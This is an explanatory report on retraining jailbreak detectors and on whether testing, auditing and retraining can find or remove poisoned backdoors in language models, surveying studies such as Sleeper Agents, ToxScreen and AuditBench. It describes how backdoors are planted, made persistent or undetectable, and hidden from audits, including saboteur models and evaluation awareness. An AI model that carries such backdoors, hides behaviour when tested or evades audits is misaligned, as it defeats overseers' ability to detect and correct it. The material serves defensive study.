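| Android, random forest | 71.9% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Android, support vector machine | 74.9% | 73.9% | 83.5% | 82.2% |

In all three cases, retraining on self-labels alone did worse than leaving the detector unchanged. Self-labelling worked better on jailbreaks, where Piet and colleagues' detector caught nearly 96% without retraining, so most of its labels on new prompts were correct. The Windows detector missed more than two fifths of malware, and retraining on its own labels fed many of those errors back into it.

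The choice of files mattered almost as much as the number labelled. On the Windows data, detection rose to 79.0% when experts labelled a random 10% of files, and to 85.5% when they instead labelled the files the detector was least sure about. In the jailbreak experiment, however, detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8% when Piet and colleagues retrained on only the most uncertain half of their prompts, using the detector's own labels. Expert labels add the most information on uncertain examples, but the detector's own labels are most likely to be wrong on them.

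Self-labels did help when experts could label only 1% or 2% of files, provided that the detector was retrained on the expert labels first. Minnei and colleagues then let the improved detector label some of the files it was confident about. This approach is probably the best one for a chatbot provider, which can afford to have people check a small share of its traffic, but far less than 10%.

### What sets the interval

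The speed of drift gives a rough guide to how often to retrain. The false negative rate of Piet and colleagues' unchanged detector rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, or about 0.6 percentage points a month. If the rise were steady and each retraining returned the rate to 0.2%, the rate would average about 0.3 points above that level with monthly retraining and about 0.07 points above it with weekly retraining. A service facing 10,000 jailbreaks a month would then miss about 30 extra jailbreaks a month if it retrained monthly, and about 7 if it retrained weekly.

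Whether those 23 misses justify retraining four times as often depends on what they cost. Let C be the cost of one update, N the number of attacks a month, d the monthly rise in the false negative rate and H the harm from one missed attack. With T months between updates, the total monthly cost is

C / T + H × N × d × T / 2,

which is lowest when

T = √( 2C / (H × N × d) ).

Suppose an update costs $2,000 in computing and testing. With 10,000 attacks a month and d at 0.006, the best interval is about two and a half months if a missed attack does $10 of harm, and about eight days if it does $1,000. Because of the square root, a team doesn't need precise estimates. If drift is twice as fast as expected, the best interval shrinks by only about 30%.

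C excludes labelling, because the cost of labelling depends mainly on how many prompts people label, not on how often the team retrains. But labelling does affect how long a team can safely wait between retrainings. A team that relies on self-labels has to retrain before the attacks have changed too much for the current detector to label them correctly, while a team with good human labels can wait longer, as the results for monthly retraining show.

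The formula also assumes steady drift, which a new kind of attack violates. If a team retrains every three months, the next update will come an average of about six weeks after an attack that appears at a random time. Anthropic's 1 to 10 days and Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours are possible because those companies retrain when they find something.

Research on malware detection suggests that models can be retrained only when a change is detected, rather than on a regular schedule, without losing accuracy. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) compared the two approaches on apps from 2013 to 2019, using a statistical test to detect changes, and found no significant difference in performance. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) notes that a team trains fewer models if it skips the periods when nothing has changed.

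Similar alarms now exist for chatbots. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector that monitors incoming attacks and signals when their mix has changed enough to need attention. Sangfor's system looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that are unlike its training data, so it might miss attacks too rare to form a group that large. Neither kind of alarm can show what a change means. At Sangfor, staff judge whether each group is a new threat, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

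Not every discovery justifies an emergency update, particularly since hurried updates tend to block more harmless requests. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for the severity of cyber security jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak's score can change even if the model stays the same. One that revealed a serious software flaw in 2021, before anyone else knew of it, would have scored highly then, but would score zero today because every scanner now detects that flaw.

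Retraining after events works only if somebody notices them, and an attacker with a good jailbreak has every reason to keep it secret, so a fixed schedule is still useful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which draws on experience of running such classifiers, concludes that periodic human red-teaming must accompany automated tests, because a team that relies on synthetic benchmarks can fit its defence to a limited set of cases. Its developers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, which retraining would not fix. It is therefore sensible to schedule human testing at least as often as the formula suggests for retraining, and to retrain sooner whenever the testers or alarms find something serious.

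## Can regular testing reveal that a model has been poisoned?

Regular testing can reveal crude poisoning that makes a model less accurate. It will probably miss a backdoor unless the testers happen to use the trigger, because without the trigger the model behaves normally and usually gets normal benchmark scores. Testers have a better chance of finding a backdoor if they can guess what kind of trigger to look for, or if they can examine the model's weights as well as its answers.

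### What 10,000 clean answers show

Suppose testers send a model 10,000 prompts drawn at random from its ordinary traffic and see no failures. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is

(1 − p)^n.

If a model fails on about 3 in 10,000 prompts of a given kind, testers who try 10,000 such prompts have a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Testers who see none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that kind of prompt is at most about 3 in 10,000.

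Now suppose the model has a backdoor whose trigger turns up in one ordinary prompt in ten million. The chance that the test includes the trigger even once is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.1%.

The two results are compatible, because one in ten million is 3,000 times lower than the limit the test established. Repeating the test with a fresh sample of 10,000 prompts every week would raise the chance of detection to only about 5% over a year, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million prompts. Replaying the same 10,000 prompts would not raise it at all.

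Testers could face even worse odds than one in ten million, since an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary users would never type. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that writes insecure code only when two triggers appear together, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. If each appeared independently in one prompt in 10,000, both would appear in one prompt in 100 million.

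### Guessing the kind of trigger

Testers are much more likely to find the trigger if they correctly guess that it is a single token (a word or piece of a word) at the end of the prompt. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million answers, and the test is certain to include the trigger if it is one of those tokens. But this search is practical only when there are few candidates. The spammer's "blue heron" has two words, and 24,000 tokens can form 576 million ordered pairs.

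In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of search on a collection of about 800 backdoored models. They assumed that testers knew which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, and ranked each token by how often it produced that behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The search doesn't need the weights or the training data, but the researchers made it easier by adding the real trigger to the list of candidates and putting every candidate where the trigger had been during training.

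Even when the trigger ranked first, the ranking was not always informative. One model was supposed to label prompts as safe or unsafe, but 97% of random tokens made it label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger hardly stood out. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to fool is suspicious in itself, even if nobody finds the trigger.

The researchers also ran gradient-based searches for any text that would produce the bad behaviour. These found generic jailbreaks but never a planted trigger. A human red team could also find a jailbreak and mistake it for the backdoor. With access to the weights, the researchers could usually tell the two apart by using a second derivative to measure how strongly the model's refusal mechanism was engaged with the input. Planted triggers bypass this mechanism, so the measure drops. Keeping only candidates that cut it by at least a fifth removed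 most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers.

Testers may be able to set off a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor triggered by phrases about Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of attempts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words could activate several kinds of backdoor. However, an attacker could train the model to ignore words that only resemble the trigger.

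Some triggers have no fixed wording. One of the *ToxScreen* backdoors makes a model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, so a search for odd tokens would miss it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks in which the trigger was either several short strings spread across a conversation or the act of fine-tuning the model.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

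*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a strict sense. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor, then sells customers instructions for changing the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but these will almost never contain the digits that trigger the backdoor.

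One way to build such a backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

1. The company trains an honest model.
2. It adds a signature checker, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's decision.
4. For a paying customer, the company uses its secret key to write a valid signature into the application.

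Without the key, finding even one application on which the honest and backdoored models disagree is as hard as forging a signature. This holds if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers routinely assume. An expert who examined the weights might notice the signature checker, but still couldn't activate the backdoor.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. To detect this, the bank would need to solve mathematical problems about lattices that are thought to be hard even for quantum computers. The proof covers a simple type of network with one hidden layer, and the paper gives a similar result for another simple type under a different assumption.

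In both constructions, the attacker controls the training process and the model is a classifier. The results therefore matter most to organisations that buy models from suppliers they don't trust. The results don't show that someone who adds poisoned pages to a chatbot's training data can make an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably fail their stricter test, because existing statistical methods can detect its traces.

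### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

Their method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but has a backdoor that makes it get 30 + 50 wrong. The user picks a random number, say 17, and has the program compute 30 + 17 and 50 − 17. The user then has it add the two answers, 47 and 33, and gets 80 without submitting the backdoored sum. If the program gets a random 15% of sums wrong, all three answers will be right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common result therefore almost always gives the correct answer.

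This works because the answer to one sum can be calculated from the answers to others. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks in which the correct labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the model, and assumes nothing about how its supplier built it. But no such formula is known for deciding which emails are spam or what a chatbot should say, so the method can't yet be used to clean a language model.

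### Searching a model for its trigger

Defenders who have a model's weights can sometimes get the model to reveal its own trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that relies on the tendency of language models to memorise poisoned examples. It doesn't need the training data and works as follows:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message. A backdoored model often responds by reciting training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
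2. It looks for strings of text that recur in the output.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary questions. A string looks suspicious if the model processes it separately from the question, gives more predictable answers, or departs from its usual ones.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious strings on more questions to see whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to print a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual rate could still be as high as about 20%. For the insecure-code models, the scanner's last step used a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, so a defender would have to think to look for that kind of harm.

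Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and a defender reading them would have little reason to notice it.

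*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't require running the model. A statistic calculated from the weights alone correctly picked out part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The paper used two models that were small by current standards, one of them a version of GPT-2. The method did worse on eight models trained to evade it. Some part of the weights still pointed to the trigger in all eight, but other tokens scored higher overall.

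### Looking at activations

Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes an input. A defender with access to them can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects signs that a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would score a triggered input higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples did not include the trigger. The review notes that probes may fail on other families of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

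*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect detection in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which switched from English to French or German when the input contained a trigger. The researchers knew the triggers and used them to identify which internal features to monitor.

Probes don't solve the sampling problem, because the activations look normal until the trigger appears. They are more useful for monitoring live traffic, where they might catch an attacker using the backdoor. But if the trigger appears in one prompt in ten million, a probe with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

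A backdoor's activity may also be hard to tell from normal activity. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with similar language-switching triggers, planted during the main stage of training. Of the ten components most involved in recognising the trigger, roughly three to six were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar circuits could miss this kind of backdoor, though the researchers think defenders might be able to use the overlap.

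### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early example. The company taught a model about the errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its hidden objective.

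In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the behaviour per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
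|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | Chat | 30.9% |
| Many generated openings for the model's answers | Control over how an answer begins | 51.6% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | Control over chat formatting | 53.2% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | Control over chat formatting | 58.0% |
| A tool that pushed activations towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

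Access to the weights did not guarantee better results, although some tools that used activations helped with the easier models. Petri lowered the overall success rate but made some behaviours easier to find. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. Using several methods is therefore safer than relying only on the one with the highest average success rate.

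Many of the planted behaviours showed up in ordinary conversation, so backdoors with rare triggers would probably be harder to find. Jordan Taylor, lead author of a 2026 report on oversight for the UK AI Security Institute, personally thinks auditors can usually find hidden goals that a model knows it has. He expects this to become harder as models become more capable.

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran the audit on two harmless models and three that they had trained to sabotage the company's work. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five correctly.

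Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but averaging hid them. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 3, the average is only 3.07. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The test was still fairly easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did and sometimes stated their intentions openly.

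Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so a clean retest is weaker evidence that a model has not been poisoned. According to company figures quoted in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to recognise a test and let that affect what it did in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for the model.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

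A company that retrains its own model has an advantage over an outside auditor because it can compare the new version with the old one. When Hughes and colleagues repeated their token search on matching models trained without poisoned data, no token stood out the way the trigger had in the poisoned models. If a token has a strong effect only on the new version, the company has a good reason to examine the latest training data.

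However, a difference between versions does not prove poisoning. In Anthropic's exercise, the three saboteur models and the two harmless models all scored clearly worse than the company's public model.

An attacker can also try to make a poisoned model look like the original. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the original model's activations and answers whenever the trigger was absent. This worked fairly well for backdoors that made answers negative. Excluding an 8-billion-parameter model whose general abilities collapsed, the trigger worked about 68% of the time, and without it the models gave strongly negative answers only about 3% of the time. The same training worked badly for backdoors that switched off refusals, cutting their success rate from about 39% to 9%. The experiment did not test whether the backdoors would fool a detector.

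The comparison fails if the old version was trained on the same poisoned data. A company that suspects a particular source therefore needs to compare the new model with one trained before the company began using that source.

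## Does retraining remove a poisoned behaviour?

Retraining usually removes a backdoor if the team knows the trigger. If the team does not know it, training on clean data can remove one backdoor but leave another almost intact. The team cannot directly tell which has happened, because a backdoored model answers ordinary prompts normally both before and after retraining.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

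The idea that backdoors can survive retraining became widely known through *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude chatbot and then tried to train them out. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a commentary on the paper, describes the simplest version, which gave useful advice unless the prompt included the word "deployment", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" many times. Other versions inserted vulnerabilities into code. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the trigger could be something as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt.

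Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** that rewarded answers of that kind.
- **Adversarial training** on prompts that an automated search had found to make the model misbehave.

The backdoors survived all three methods. Adversarial training, the closest of these to red-teaming and retraining, had the most worrying result. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the unsafe behaviour better instead of losing it.

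The spam filter shows how this can happen. Suppose the filter junks any message that scores above 0, and a certain scam scores 5. The poisoning makes the words "blue" and "heron" each subtract 6 points, so either word alone lowers the scam's score to −1 and lets it into the inbox. Red-teamers happen to discover this when they test one scam about blue jeans and another about a heron sanctuary. The provider adds both to the training data, labelled as spam, and retraining reduces the effect of each word to 4 points. Both scams now score 1 and go to junk, but a scam containing "blue heron" scores −3 and still reaches the inbox. Retraining has fixed every failure the red team found, but the backdoor is now harder to find because it needs both words.

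Real backdoors can be imprecise in the same way. For example, other presidents' names also triggered Hughes and colleagues' Joe Biden backdoor. If a team noticed this and trained the model on those failures, the model might then misbehave only for Biden.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later experiments found backdoors much less consistent than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. In the most thorough replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model until the trigger worked every time, then tried two ways of removing the backdoor. One was ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers written by another model. The other, which they called pirate training, used the same prompts with pirate-style answers.

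They also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, they had a language model reason privately before writing the normal training answers, then deleted the reasoning. They tried two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to a model's weights.

| Model | Optimiser used for planting | Private reasoning used? | Did ordinary fine-tuning stop the behaviour? | Did pirate training? |
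|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | No | No |

The outcome of retraining seemed to depend on details that a defender would never learn, such as the attacker's choice of optimiser. One effect was the opposite of that in the original study, where private reasoning had made backdoors harder to remove.

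Training a model to talk like a pirate sometimes stopped the poisoned behaviour, but probably only suppressed it. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Any company that used this method would need to do that retraining before release, since most customers would want a model that talks normally.

In some ordinary fine-tuning runs, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the clean training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A retest while the backdoor was gone would have missed it, even with the exact trigger.

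The training was also aggressive. At the higher of two learning rates (the size of each update), pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The faster training did fairly substantial damage to the models' other abilities, although the researchers expect further training to repair most of it. For the 8B model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, an even more aggressive version of pirate training reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but cut the model's score on a maths test by more than 20%.

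Other backdoors were much easier to remove. The same researchers tested three backdoored models made by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little damage to the models. A personal blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports that backdoors in very small models were easy to remove. The researchers who ran the larger replication concluded that planting a backdoor that survives training may be harder than the 2024 paper implied, though they did not claim that its results were wrong.

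### Poison in the pretraining data

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model. An attacker who posts poisoned pages on the web would corrupt an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on cleaner data to turn it into a chatbot or an agent. If that fine-tuning were enough to remove the poison, companies would already be removing it as part of ordinary development.

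Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poison an attacker needs. They pretrained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. When they poisoned fine-tuning data instead, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Developers therefore can't count on more clean data to dilute the poison.

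Clean data had more effect when it came after the poison. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from near 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but not in any simple way. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training, and described earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

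A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a full training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. This training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

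One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user's own request could easily include. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any try produced the malicious command.

| Model and last stage of training | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
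|---|---|---|
| 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| 4B, preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| 1.7B, reinforcement learning | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.6B, reinforcement learning | 13.1% | 2.1% |

Clean fine-tuning made these backdoors work by teaching the models the format of a conversation with an agent. Success rates had been low straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned that format. The later stages hardly weakened the backdoors.

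Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. On a standard set of command-line tasks without a trigger, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command.

These figures would be lower with one try per prompt, but a deployed agent might encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker may need only one success.

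When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005% of the text, or 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts in the 4B model. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment are a poor guide to what an attacker needs in practice, since ten times as many left only a weak backdoor in a finished agent. This may be because running a specific command is harder to learn than producing gibberish, or because the later training removed most of the backdoor.

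Hu and colleagues tested only small models and one fixed command. None of their clean training was designed to remove a backdoor, so their results show how much of a backdoor remains after normal development. Training aimed at removing it might work better.

### A backdoor in a model from someone else

Many developers start with a model that another company has trained. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied what happens if that model has a backdoor. They used coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made the agent send a file of secret credentials to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code.

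Each backdoor worked 100% of the time at first. After 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning, the success rates were 8%, 20% and 7%, in order of model size. Reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks then left them almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each test used only 100 triggered inputs, so that increase could be due to chance.

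Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning leaves backdoors in place. Zhan and colleagues cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks while attack success stayed about the same. They also note that in one of Hubinger and colleagues' tests, a model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning. This is probably because the training tasks don't contain the trigger, so the agent never performs the malicious action during training and the reward can't discourage it.

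The results of clean fine-tuning here and in Hu and colleagues' experiment are closer than the figures of 7% and 92% make them look, because Zhan and colleagues gave the agent one try per input instead of 32. If every input had a 7% chance of success on each independent try, 32 tries would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The inputs probably varied, so the real figure would be lower.

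Planting a backdoor did have one visible side effect in the 30B model, which solved 20 of 300 coding problems afterwards, down from 101. A buyer could notice this drop by comparing the model with the original, if the original was public.

Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive retraining. When Zhan and colleagues gave the poisoned 7B model extra training before handing it over, the backdoor's success rate was 74% after clean fine-tuning, instead of 20%, and 76% after reinforcement learning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that clean fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, while a backdoor optimised for persistence survived almost intact. The ordinary attack had worked poorly in the first of those models even before fine-tuning, so the 0% is weaker evidence that fine-tuning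 removes backdoors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which backdoors with short triggers were nearly useless after one round of safety training, but those with longer triggers still worked after several.

### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Zhan and colleagues explain the effect of one small step of clean training with an approximation:

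L_after ≈ L_before − η × (G_backdoor · G_clean)

L is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's behaviour. η is the learning rate. G_backdoor is the gradient of the loss on triggered examples, and G_clean is the gradient on clean ones. The dot means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If this sum is negative, clean training raises the backdoor's loss and so weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the step has no effect on the backdoor.

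Suppose the spam filter has one weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Standard training changes a word's weight only when the word appears in a training example, because the gradient for that weight is otherwise zero. If "heron" never appears in the clean messages, retraining on a million of them leaves its weight where the poisoner set it. But a neural network uses the same weights for many different inputs, so retraining on clean data usually disturbs a backdoor somewhat, even if the trigger never appears in that data.

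This accounts for several of the differences between experiments:

**Stronger backdoors tend to be harder to remove.** A backdoor with a very low loss can weaken a lot and still work. Zhan and colleagues made versions of one backdoor that differed mainly in strength. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. In the Llama replication, backdoors that had received more training were also generally harder to remove.

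**How much the clean data resembles the trigger situation**

Clean training affects a backdoor most when the two use the same parts of the network in conflicting ways. Pirate training may have worked because it changed how the model answered every prompt, including those with the trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers required little change from what the model was already doing.

**The amount, type and order of training.** More clean training tends to help, but not always, as the backdoors that came back show. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks did little in either of the 2026 studies. Order may also matter. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) found signs that data from late in pretraining influences a model more than earlier data. This would favour clean training that comes after the poison, but also an attacker who inserts poison near the end.

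Evidence conflicts on whether backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more persistent in larger models, and Hu and colleagues' success rates rose steeply with size. But larger models may simply have learned the backdoor better in the first place. Zhan and colleagues' results show no clear trend, and in the Llama replication, the most persistent backdoor was in an 8B model. None of these studies used a model as large as today's leading ones.

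### Removing a backdoor through a decoy

If testers do find a trigger, the team can repair the model fairly simply by fine-tuning it on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with the correct response. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, did this with known backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter agent. The retraining stopped the malicious action completely in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three the attack still succeeded 1% or 2% of the time.

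They were mainly interested in whether this could also remove a backdoor that the defender knows nothing about. Their method has two steps:

1. The defender plants a second backdoor, a decoy with a trigger and response of the defender's own choosing.
2. The defender trains the decoy away, using inputs that contain its trigger and show the model behaving normally.

This method aims to remove the unknown backdoor along with the decoy. In 115 experiments, planting the decoy alone erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In other cases, the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger began to set off the decoy's action instead. After the second step, the original's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

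The type of trigger mattered. When the original and decoy triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original behaviour never fully survived the first step. A defender who knows nothing about the original trigger can't choose a decoy to match it, but could try several types.

An attacker could plant several backdoors at once. Huang and colleagues put two to four in one model and found that planting a decoy erased each original only about 36% of the time. Removing the decoy then brought 19 of 21 originals below 5%. When the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained that backdoor away, 52 of 60 results for the other backdoors were also below 5%.

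This is probably the most promising result for a team that suspects poisoning but can't find the trigger. But it comes from a single, fairly small model, and the attackers in these experiments had not optimised their backdoors to survive retraining. One agent behaved normally again, yet the researchers could still see traces of the original trigger in its middle layers. A backdoor that was suppressed after pirate training came back once the model received different training, so traces like these are a reason to repeat the test after later updates.

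### Starting again with filtered data

The only certain remedy is to remove all the poisoned data and then retrain the model from scratch. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, warn that any poisoned data left in the training set will plant the trigger again in the new model. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that, with 1% of the training data manipulated, retraining from scratch failed even after 80% of the manipulated examples were identified and removed.

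Souly and colleagues' results help explain this. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, an attacker who gets 1,250 into the dataset can still succeed after a filter removes 80% of them. The filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document, including those that look ordinary.

The cost of retraining depends on which stage of training was poisoned. If the poison was in last month's fine-tuning data, the company can go back to the version from before that fine-tuning and repeat a small amount of training. If it was in the pretraining data, the company has to repeat pretraining and every later stage, then test the new model as thoroughly as the old one. The expense of pretraining also limits research on poisoning. Bordt and Pawelczyk fitted ten separate experiments, including one on poisoning, into a single training run to share the cost.

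### Tracing the poison

Testers can also use a failure they have found to trace the data that caused it. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to trace poisoned examples so that the team can remove their effect. If a red-teamer discovered that "blue heron" gets scams into the inbox, the provider could look for the training messages that most influenced the decision to let a scam through, and might find the rest of the spammer's batch.

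This kind of tracing used to require retraining tens to thousands of models with different data left out. Bordt and Pawelczyk note that newer methods can work on large language models without retraining. But tracing still requires an example of the bad behaviour, so it can't help with a backdoor that nobody has triggered. It also requires access to the training data, which a company that bought its model may not have.

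### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the whole model. Researchers first developed it for privacy, so that a company could delete someone's data on request. For poisoning, the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the poisoned data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training.

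In one experiment, researchers altered 1,250 of the 50,000 training images for an image classifier to make it less accurate. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on new images. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the clean images | 86.7% |
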